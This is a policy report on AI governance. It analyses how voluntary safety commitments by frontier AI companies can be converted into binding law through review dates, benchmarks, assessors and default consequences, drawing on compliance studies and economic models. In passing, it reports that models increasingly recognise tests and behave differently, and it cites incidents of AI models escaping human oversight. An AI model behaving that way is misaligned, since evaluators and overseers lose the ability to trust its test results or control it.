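# Review dates and benchmarks for converting voluntary AI commitments into binding obligations

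## Voluntary commitments, binding duties and how one can become the other

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products, such as chatbots and coding agents. A small number of companies make the most capable models, often called frontier models. Since 2023 these companies have made many public promises about safety, including promises to test models before release, publish the results and guard the models against theft. No law backed most of these promises when the companies made them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

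Governments have often accepted voluntary commitments as a stopgap while they work on legislation. The stopgap can last indefinitely if nobody has settled how it ends. One remedy is to set a review date and a benchmark when the commitment is made. On that date, somebody compares what has happened with the benchmark, and a legal duty replaces the commitment if the results fall short.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no regulator or court can enforce as such. A binding obligation is a duty set by law, with a body that can enforce it and a penalty for breach. A code of practice is a written set of measures that companies may sign; some codes stand alone, while others show how to meet an existing legal duty. A company that has signed a commitment or a code is a signatory. Conversion means turning a voluntary commitment into a binding obligation. This report uses "conversion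 clause", which is not an established legal term, for the terms that set when conversion happens, what evidence it depends on, who decides and what the result is.

### From bare promise to enforceable duty

The weak end of the scale is easiest to see in the promises that the Biden administration obtained in July 2023. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They would:

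- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming;
- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
- invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
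- publish reports on the abilities and limits of each significant new model;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023, bringing the total to 15 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

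Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. It is easy to tell whether a company has published a report with a new model, but hard to say what would count as failing to "work toward" something. Even the testing promise is vague. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the promise gave no detail on what the testing would look like or who would do it, and that the companies were going to red-team their models anyway.

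In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in the announcement, but it did see one indirect route to enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices and has treated broken public promises as deception before. This does constrain companies, but the offence would be misleading the public, so a company that openly withdrew its promise before breaking it would be much harder to pursue.

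The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, are a firmer kind of promise. They mainly required each company to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts four more companies that had joined by March 2025. The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's database of AI governance documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

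In its framework, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate countermeasures. It explains how it chose the thresholds, how it will keep risk below them, and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no countermeasure is enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They agreed to assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they carry it out, and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking them.

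Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, calls promises with this structure "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, then certain protections must be in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises his argument that people who disagree about whether a catastrophe is near can still agree on what to do if a given capability appears, and that voluntary adoption gives lawmakers a prototype.

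The Seoul commitments had a deadline, and they state that people inside or outside the company should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But each company writes its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the problem of acting alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares governance regimes and ranks voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design, in part because participants select themselves and revise their promises unilaterally.

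The next step on the scale is a code backed by law. Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, but they must meet the duties in the EU's AI Act that the code helps them fulfil. For example, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A law may also give a regulator a backup power to impose rules if a voluntary code fails.

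A statute such as California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, is at the strong end. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists the law's main duties for large developers, which include publishing a safety framework and putting it into practice. This framework is recognisably the document that companies promised in Seoul, but the statute makes it enforceable in court. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

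Later commitments are not always more binding than earlier ones. A year after SB 53, six companies signed the September 2026 White House accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported no enforcement mechanism.

### How the 2023 promises were supposed to end

The White House described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and added that safety would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. The companies "intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect" until "regulations covering substantially the ...".

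That sentence sets no date, so nobody has to review whether the promises are working. It also gives no usable test for when they end. SB 53 covers safety frameworks and the reporting of serious incidents, while the 2023 list also includes watermarks, rewards for finding flaws and research on climate change. It is unclear whether a single state's statute ends all eight promises, only the ones it overlaps with, or none of them, and the White House appointed nobody to decide. There is also no consequence if regulations never arrive. The promises would continue, and the companies say only that they "intend" even this.

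The sentence also doesn't help anyone who wants conversion, because it ends the commitments when law arrives but doesn't trigger legislation when a company breaks them. Under these terms, a company could break all eight commitments the day after signing without bringing regulation any closer.

A president cannot promise a statute on behalf of Congress, so the drafters had little power to attach a binding consequence. They could still have set a date, a test and someone to apply it, for example by naming a month in which a federal agency would publish a finding on each company. The administration rewrote other parts of the text for the new signatories in September 2023, but the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* repeats the sentence on duration word for word.

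### The parts of a conversion clause

A clause needs five parts to work. Suppose a company promises to hire an outside auditor to examine its safety controls, and the legislature agrees to delay regulation.

| Part | What it settles | In the auditor promise |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When somebody has to look | The review starts on 1 March 2028, whether or not anyone has complained. |
| Benchmark | What counts as good enough | An independent auditor has published findings on every model that the company released in the previous year. |
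| Assessor | Who compares the facts with the benchmark | A public regulator, which the company neither pays nor appoints, examines the evidence. |
| Decision rule | How a finding becomes a result | If the regulator finds one released model without a published audit, the promise has failed. |
| Default consequence | What happens if nobody takes any further decision | Ninety days after a failed review, a duty to undergo audits, already written into law, takes effect unless the legislature votes to stop it. |

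The date in the table is a review date, a day fixed in advance on which somebody must assess the arrangement. An expiry date, set by what lawyers call a sunset clause, is the day a rule lapses unless somebody renews it. Either date can serve as a trigger, the event or finding that starts the next step, as can a regulator's report or a serious accident.

The benchmark has an inner structure as well. The measure is the quantity that somebody observes, in this case the share of released models with a published audit. The benchmark is the level that the review demands, which is all of them. Given as a number on the measure, with a legal or promised effect when somebody crosses it, a benchmark is a threshold. (Machine-learning researchers also use "benchmark" for a set of tasks or questions that scores an AI model. "Model test" is a safer name for that.)

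The decision rule should be separate from the benchmark when a commitment has several signatories, though combining them does little harm when there is only one. If five of six signatories publish their audits and one does not, the benchmark alone cannot settle whether the duty falls on that one, on all six or on the whole industry, including firms that never signed. Companies will behave differently under each rule. A rule that binds everybody for one firm's failure gives the signatories a reason to police each other, but it also means that firms that kept their commitments can be bound because another did not.

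Real texts tend to have only some of the parts. In December 2026 the six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The hiring pledge has a date but a very weak benchmark, since a signed contract would satisfy it.

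*Article 56* of the EU's AI Act comes much closer. It set a date (2 August 2025), a test (whether the code was finished and adequate) and an assessor (the EU's AI Office), and it gave the Commission power to impose common rules if the code failed. But under the article the Commission "may" use that power, so common rules were not the default consequence of failure. If the code had failed and the Commission had done nothing, no common rules would have followed, although the duties in the Act would have stood.

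### What a benchmark can be about

Benchmarks differ in their subject, and three subjects matter for conversion: the technology, the conduct of the signatories, and outcomes in the world.

A technology benchmark is based on how capable or dangerous models are. It may use a score on a model test, an expert judgement that a model could help somebody build a weapon, or training compute (the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model). Most thresholds in company safety frameworks are of this type, and they are hard to write well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the existing ones as ad hoc and often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can defend its own pace of release while claiming to be about as safe as its rivals. The tests behind these thresholds are also becoming less reliable because, as Bengio and colleagues reported, models increasingly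 distinguish tests from real use.

Conduct benchmarks measure whether signatories did what they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses the 2023 promises as such a benchmark. Checking conduct, such as whether a company published a report, doesn't require a theory of machine intelligence. But the results are less informative when a promise is vague, because vague promises are easy to keep.

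Outcome benchmarks concern incidents and harm, such as frauds, cyberattacks, injuries and deaths. The public cares about these outcomes, but the records are poor. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of scams, blackmail and similar crimes committed with AI-generated content, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

Problems arise when a clause uses one of these benchmarks as if it were another. In the auditor example, suppose every company hires an auditor, every auditor publishes, and the 2028 review finds that all the companies kept their promise. Meanwhile, the models have become capable of things that a yearly audit would never catch. A clause with only a conduct benchmark would leave the promise as it is, even though advances in the technology have made it inadequate.

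A clause that makes a voluntary audit commitment binding as soon as any model passes a set level of training compute should not be described as holding companies to their word. The new duty would apply equally to a firm that had audited all its models and one that had audited none, so the clause would give neither a reason to keep the commitment. A firm that broke its commitment with smaller models would also never trigger the clause. Regulating models above that level of compute may still be right, but the justification has to be the danger they pose, and the clause should be written for that purpose.

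Outcomes are an unreliable measure of whether voluntary commitments work. Two years without a serious incident may mean that the audits worked, that the companies were lucky, or that nobody reported what went wrong. A serious incident may come from a company that never signed, or from a cause that no audit would have addressed. For the rare and very large harms that most worry supporters of these commitments, an outcome benchmark also takes effect too late to be useful.

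The 2023 commitments contain a small example of the muddle. In the July text, promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a technology benchmark that determines which conduct counts. The White House gave examples of existing models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, but no measure of power, and it left unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release. If it meant the day of release, a company that trailed the leader could release its best model yet without having to report on its safety. The September text closes that gap by comparing a new model with the company's own most advanced one, but it still includes no measure of power, so anyone scoring a company's conduct has to settle that technical question first.

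A better clause uses each kind of benchmark for a different purpose. Reviewers can use conduct to judge whether a promise has failed. They can use the state of the technology to help decide which models need a duty and how strict it should be, even if every promise has been kept. Once the records are good enough, they can use outcomes to judge whether the rules are reducing harm, which is still worth checking after the rules become law.

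## The argument for making commitments convert, and the objections

The argument for a conversion clause rests on four premises:

1. Detailed safety rules written today may turn out to be wrong.
2. Companies do not reliably keep promises that nobody can enforce.
3. Companies will keep a promise if they believe that breaking it will bring a law.
4. A government that fixes a date and a test today will still honour them when the date comes.

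Together, the premises support letting companies try safety practices for a fixed period, with a law to follow if they fail. The argument gives no reason to wait to anyone who thinks good rules are already within reach, or to legislate if they trust the companies. The premises about threats and dates get less attention, but if either is false, a conversion clause mostly just postpones regulation.

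### Writing rules too early

Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, would rather have companies show that a practice works before a legislature writes it into law. He was writing from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as companies released their safety frameworks. He argues that regulators would have to anticipate poorly studied harms and rely on new safeguards, and that a bad rule can do lasting damage. One of his examples is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to review the environmental effects of major projects. Full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years, which has delayed clean energy projects.

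The 2023 White House commitments illustrate his point. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that the same commitments applied to companies with very different businesses, so firms that largely do not develop models promised to guard model weights. If Congress had enacted the list as it stood, every company would have had unclear duties, and some would also have had a pointless one.

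Acting too late can also do harm, as Wildeford accepts. The 1911 collapse of a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Lawmakers can learn from a local disaster, but the worst harms people fear from AI might leave no second chance. Existing law helps only in part. The Federal Communications Commission fined a political consultant $6 million under a 1991 robocall law for using a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage voters, but only after the calls had been made.

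So the premise is strong for some rules and weak for others. Nobody knows what score on a model test should stop a release, and any number written into law now would probably be a bad choice. A duty to publish a safety framework, or to let an independent auditor in, depends much less on how the technology develops. Legislating on fewer subjects would also limit mistakes. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* would confine federal safety standards to cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of human control, although somebody would still have to decide how much risk in each area is too much.

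### How well companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the fullest check on the 2023 commitments, whose wording it also criticised. It covers all 16 signatories. Its researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own words. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats to its models. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the full team settled the rest.

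The average company met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83.3%. Apple had the lowest, at 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight promises differ widely:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar labels | 92% | Half the companies make no audio or image models, so most of these scores mean little. |
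| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 companies report what their models can do. |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams. |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing with government. |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every type of risk on the list. |
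| AI for society's problems | 35% | No company met the indicator for helping citizens understand AI. |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero. |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero. |

The study reports two different averages for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The introduction lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, but the table of scores gives it full marks.

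The largest developers did better than the rest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. But a high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed a company's behavior. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%, and the researchers suspected that the earlier group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Every company scored a point on only two items, joining an information-sharing forum and reporting what its models can do, and the second also serves as advertising.

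Scores based on companies' own disclosures can be too low or too high. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments is a promise to publish. Companies also have good reason to say little about how they protect their model weights, so the low average for that commitment is weak evidence of poor security. Other scores may be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also has no earlier baseline, so it cannot show what the companies would have done without the promises.

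The scores show that 17 months after the first companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the signatories had promised. The companies' own claims didn't always help. Salesforce, for instance, cited a programme that pays people who find flaws in its software, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. A conversion clause can avoid this problem by requiring the company to prove its compliance by the review date. The researchers suggest something similar for future commitments, such as having each company report publicly, six months after signing, what it has done about each commitment.

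A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study by Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often AI companies change their safety frameworks without telling readers what has changed. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitment instances across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

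The study's codebook, a fixed set of rules for classifying the text, counts any statement that commits the company to a practice as a commitment, even one phrased with "may". It classifies each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added in the new version. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

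Companies had published an account for eight of the 12 pairs. The other four were all from xAI, which published none. Readers of the eight accounts would have missed 252 of the 392 material changes (64%). This strict count includes 134 changes where the company mentioned the commitment, or the general type of commitment, without saying what had happened to it. Excluding those, readers would have missed 118 changes (30%).

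Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so these 230 made up a little under half of all material changes. By the strict measure, the companies' accounts left out 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

One limitation of these numbers is that Zhu was the only person who coded the texts. A Claude model assisted with the first round, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Two other Claude models later coded a sample of 50 items. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but less well about whether the companies had announced them. Agreement on that second question was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 commonly required for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, so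 the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% one.

If early rules are often wrong, companies should revise their frameworks, and some commitments will deserve to be weakened or dropped. But the company makes these decisions alone, and outsiders often can't see what it decided. Anthropic explained at length why version 3.0 of its framework loosened its unilateral commitments, yet by Zhu's strict measure its account left out 58 of the 86 material changes.

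Legal requirements have not obviously stopped silent changes to the frameworks. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, and the EU code asks signatories to record how and why a framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with a general description. The strict rate of silent change was 60% in the three pairs that ended before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five that ended after it, but these are too few pairs to draw a conclusion about the law. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction. The gap in the existing rules is a small example of how an early rule can fail to achieve its purpose, though one more sentence in the statute would probably fix it.

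Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that reputation and the courts already enforce them to some extent. Wildeford points out that backing out of a public promise can cause outrage, and that courts can judge negligence against a practice that most of an industry has adopted. Both pressures weaken when companies drop their commitments together, and competition gives each company a reason to do so. Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed the commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Outrage also depends on someone noticing the change, which Zhu's results show is difficult.

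### Whether the prospect of a law changes behaviour

The theory of how a threatened law affects voluntary promises comes from environmental economics. The standard reference is Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), whose main results they had set out in a working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). In their model, a firm that refuses an agreement with the regulator faces some chance of a law. With a single firm, there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off, but how much the firm cuts its pollution depends on how likely the law is. If the law is likely enough, the agreement may achieve the best result for society. With several firms, an agreement is less likely because each firm may hope that the others will do enough to prevent the law.

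A simple calculation applies the same reasoning to an AI company. Suppose keeping a promise costs the company V today, and the government will decide in T years whether to impose a law that would cost the company L. The chance of the law is q if the company breaks the promise and r if the company keeps it. The company weighs future costs less than present ones, so each year of delay multiplies a cost by a discount factor d, which is less than 1.

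A company that keeps the promise can expect to pay V + r × d^T × L. One that breaks it can expect to pay q × d^T × L. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if

V ≤ (q − r) × d^T × L

Take a law that would cost 100, with q = 0.5, r = 0.1 and d = 0.9. If the review is two years away, the limit is 0.4 × 0.81 × 100 = 32.4, so the company keeps a promise that costs 32 and breaks one that costs 33. If the review is five years away, the limit falls to 23.6. Other assumptions give very different limits:

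| Situation | q | r | d | Limit at two years | Limit at five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
| The law is certain after a breach and otherwise never comes | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 81.0 | 59.0 |
| The company is in a race and cares little about later costs | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 19.6 | 6.7 |
| The law is likely whatever the company does | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
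| The law is certain whatever the company does | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The threat of a law works through the gap between q and r, so a high chance of a law has no effect by itself. Segerson and Miceli find that a more likely law brings more effort, but their probability is the chance of a law if there is no agreement. When public demand for regulation grows, the chance of a law usually rises for companies that keep their promises too. An AI disaster could make legislation almost certain and leave companies with less reason to honour their voluntary commitments than before.

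A clause that converts a promise into law on a fixed date, whatever companies do, therefore gives them no reason to keep the promise in the meantime, which is also the weakness of a clause triggered by training compute alone. A legislature may still want a fixed date because it gives companies time to prepare without requiring anyone to judge their conduct. Some companies will start early if that makes the law cheaper to obey later. But they will be preparing for the law, and will ignore any part of the promise it leaves out.

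The calculation assumes that the government can tell whether a company has kept its promise, and the scoring of the 2023 commitments suggests it often can't. Suppose a reviewer spots only half the breaches and treats the rest as promises kept. In the starting example, the chance of a law after a breach then falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the two-year limit halves to 16.2. Better evidence can therefore increase compliance as much as a harsher law can.

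Companies can also reduce the chance of a law by lobbying. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models a legislature that weighs the public interest against campaign contributions. For example, a promise might cost 30 to carry out, with the review two years away. Keeping it costs 38.1 once the remaining risk of a law is included, and breaking it costs 40.5, so the company keeps it. But if spending 10 on lobbying cut the chance of a law after a breach from 0.5 to 0.2, breaking the promise and lobbying would cost 26.2 in total, less than keeping it. A duty that takes effect by default makes lobbying harder, because the company has to win a vote instead of just preventing one.

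Glachant also describes a company that signs an agreement it does not intend to keep, simply to postpone legislation. At the same discount rate, delaying a law that would cost the company 100 is worth 19 to it if the delay lasts two years and 41 if it lasts five. This is a good argument for early review dates. Interim reports would also help, if a company that files none loses the rest of the delay.

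When a clause threatens a whole industry, each company has less reason to comply. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) studies this free-rider problem, in which a firm lets others bear the cost of avoiding a law that would apply to them all. If one company's breach raises the chance of a law by only five percentage points, its two-year limit in the example is about 4. Imposing the duty only on companies that fail solves this, but a company that never signed could then escape the duty. The clause should therefore treat refusing to sign as a failure. Otherwise a company's safest course is to promise nothing, or something so vague that it can't fail.

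Economists disagree about whether voluntary agreements are good policy even when firms keep them. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, could not rule out agreements that raise firms' costs and leave society worse off. Lyon (2000) suggests in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that agreements in which government offers help and good publicity may be weak tools it uses when political opposition blocks something stronger. The American position on AI is similar. A White House that turns to voluntary commitments because Congress won't legislate is in a poor position to threaten legislation.

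Glachant's results are mixed. In the 2004 paper, an agreement never achieves the ideal outcome but sometimes beats the law the legislature would have passed. When lobbying is very effective, this happens if the polluter discounts future costs heavily. A later version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, finds that agreements do better when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. These conclusions about patience under strong lobbying are nearly opposite, so it would be unwise to base a precise recommendation on either paper.

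*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches work best when accompanied by a strong regulatory threat. This supports the premise in general, but it is harder to apply to AI because nobody knows what the law would require, so nobody can estimate L. Some AI companies may even want a law that forces their rivals to match precautions they already take, and threatening those companies with it achieves nothing.

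### Whether the government will honour the date

A company deciding whether to keep a promise has to guess what a government will do years later, possibly under different leadership. President Biden's successor rescinded his executive order on AI, while the voluntary commitments remained in place.

Even a modest risk that a government will abandon the clause weakens it. If the chance is one in ten each year, the two-year limit in the starting example falls from 32.4 to 26.2, and the five-year limit from 23.6 to 13.9. A distant review date loses much of its force because the company discounts the cost and has good reason to doubt that the review will happen.

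The opposite risk is that the government acts against companies that have kept their promises. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* warns that a new federal framework will achieve little if the administration keeps its "unfettered, opaque export control authority" and can bypass the framework. Arbitrary power raises r in the calculation, since a company that expects punishment whatever it does has less to gain from passing a review.

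The test can also change before the date arrives. Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from the thresholds in their frameworks. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research compared with 2020–2024 rates, and gave a doubling as an example. The next version gave only "historical rates" as the comparison, while the company's announcement said it had sharpened its capability levels. If a conversion clause used "the company's own framework" as its benchmark, such an edit would make the test easier to pass. The clause should refer to a dated copy of the framework and let the assessor decide whether to accept later changes.

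A dated copy does not help if the words stay the same but models recognise the tests and behave differently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that once models do this, even full access to their weights and training logs does not restore proper oversight. The argument rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, which the paper offers as hypotheses, but the risk is real for any benchmark based on model tests. A benchmark based on conduct, such as whether an outside auditor published findings, is likely to last longer.

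The case for conversion contains a tension, because if rules written now may be wrong, a benchmark written now may be wrong too. The best reply is that a clause can set the date, the assessor and the consequence now and let a named public body update the technical measure later. Companies will then lobby that body, so its power to update needs limits, such as a deadline for changes well before the review. Some risk remains whatever a legislature chooses, and I would not call this premise secure for any date more than a few years away.

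### Self-regulation, binding rules and conversion after the September 2026 accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on voluntary internal controls and outside audits. Its text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it.

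Self-regulation has some practical advantages over legislation. The people who build a model usually know more about it than anyone in government, and a company can change a bad practice much faster than a legislature can amend a bad law. Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods, use the same ones in several countries and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* uses similar arguments to say that governments should let industries define their own best practices. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulation standard, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

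Two weeks before the accord, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the body as modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. That regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation, but federal law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI body without similar backing could write good standards and still have no way to enforce them on a company that left.

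Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies should not decide how much oversight they need. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argues that the accord leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*, "Power does not regulate itself." Technical expertise doesn't answer this objection, since a company may know exactly how risky its model is and still accept more risk than the public would. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, also sounded cautious. He said that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion", Rugaber and colleagues reported.

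The fullest demand for binding rules came on 16 September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate. They cited whistleblower accounts and incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight. They wanted the government to set mandatory standards for advanced AI and to require independent audits. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The accord that followed 13 days later included voluntary audits.

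Opponents' best argument against conversion is that it gives companies more time while their models become more dangerous. They also argue that Congress can avoid premature rules by passing a law now that gives a regulator the power to set standards and revise them as it learns. Companies would then have a legal duty from the start. If Congress is willing to do this, and the regulator has the staff and independence to do it well, a conversion clause adds little for the most serious risks.

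A Congress that is unwilling to impose a duty now might still pass a conversion clause, even though both need the same majority. A member who opposes a duty today may accept one that applies only if companies fail a fair test, particularly if the companies have said publicly that they will pass it. The clause also produces evidence about which practices work. These are the real advantages of conversion, and both depend on the legislature being reluctant or uncertain.

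Wildeford gives a historical case for turning voluntary commitments into law in stages. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and those practices later became the basis of federal aviation rules. He sees company frameworks and the Seoul commitments as early steps on the same path, with binding law to follow if companies neglect the practices or the practices prove too weak. But aviation had decades to make this transition, and he concedes that AI may move too fast for that, so governments may have to act sooner than they normally would.

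Wheeler's position is closer to this than his criticism of the accord suggests. In July 2026, after AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared system for setting standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to accept, provided that government and civil society took part in the process and the results were enforceable. The companies would contribute their expertise to standards they would then have to follow.

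The two approaches could be combined. Duties to publish frameworks, list changes to them and admit independent auditors could bind companies now, because their value depends little on how the technology develops. Technical limits could begin as commitments with an early review date. The terms on which companies would accept such a clause then become important. The coalition urged senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", and a conversion clause that suspended state law until the review would make that exchange for several years. Companies would benefit from the delay as soon as the clause passed, but the public would not know until the review whether it had gained anything in return.

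## Review dates, expiry dates and deadlines

People call both expiry dates and review dates deadlines, but the two have opposite effects when nobody acts. Suppose Congress suspended state AI laws while companies tried out a voluntary code. If the suspension expired on 1 March 2028, the state laws would return that day unless Congress voted otherwise. If Congress only had to review the suspension that day and failed to do so, the state laws would stay suspended.

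| Kind of date | What is supposed to happen | If everyone stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for performance | A company has done what it promised. | The company breaks its promise, and nothing follows unless another term attaches a consequence. |
| Review date | Somebody assesses the arrangement. | The arrangement carries on unassessed. |
| Expiry date | A rule, promise or exemption lapses unless somebody renews it. | It ends. |
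| Start date | A legal duty begins to apply. | The duty begins. |

Expiry and start dates take effect automatically, so anyone who wants a different result has to get a decision before then. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects US companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, had support in both parties but lapsed on 30 September 2025 when Congress did not extend it during a budget dispute. Congress revived it that November.

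The value of an expiry date also depends on what expires. Adding one to a bare safety promise would release the company on that day. It is more useful when attached to something the company wants to keep, such as an exemption from state law. Drafters can also make a provision continue, instead of lapsing, if nobody objects. Article 97 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to amend parts of the Act for five years from 1 August 2024, and that power renews for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

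Legal duties sometimes take effect before regulators can enforce them. Under the AI Act, duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

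### The September 2026 accord and its December deadlines

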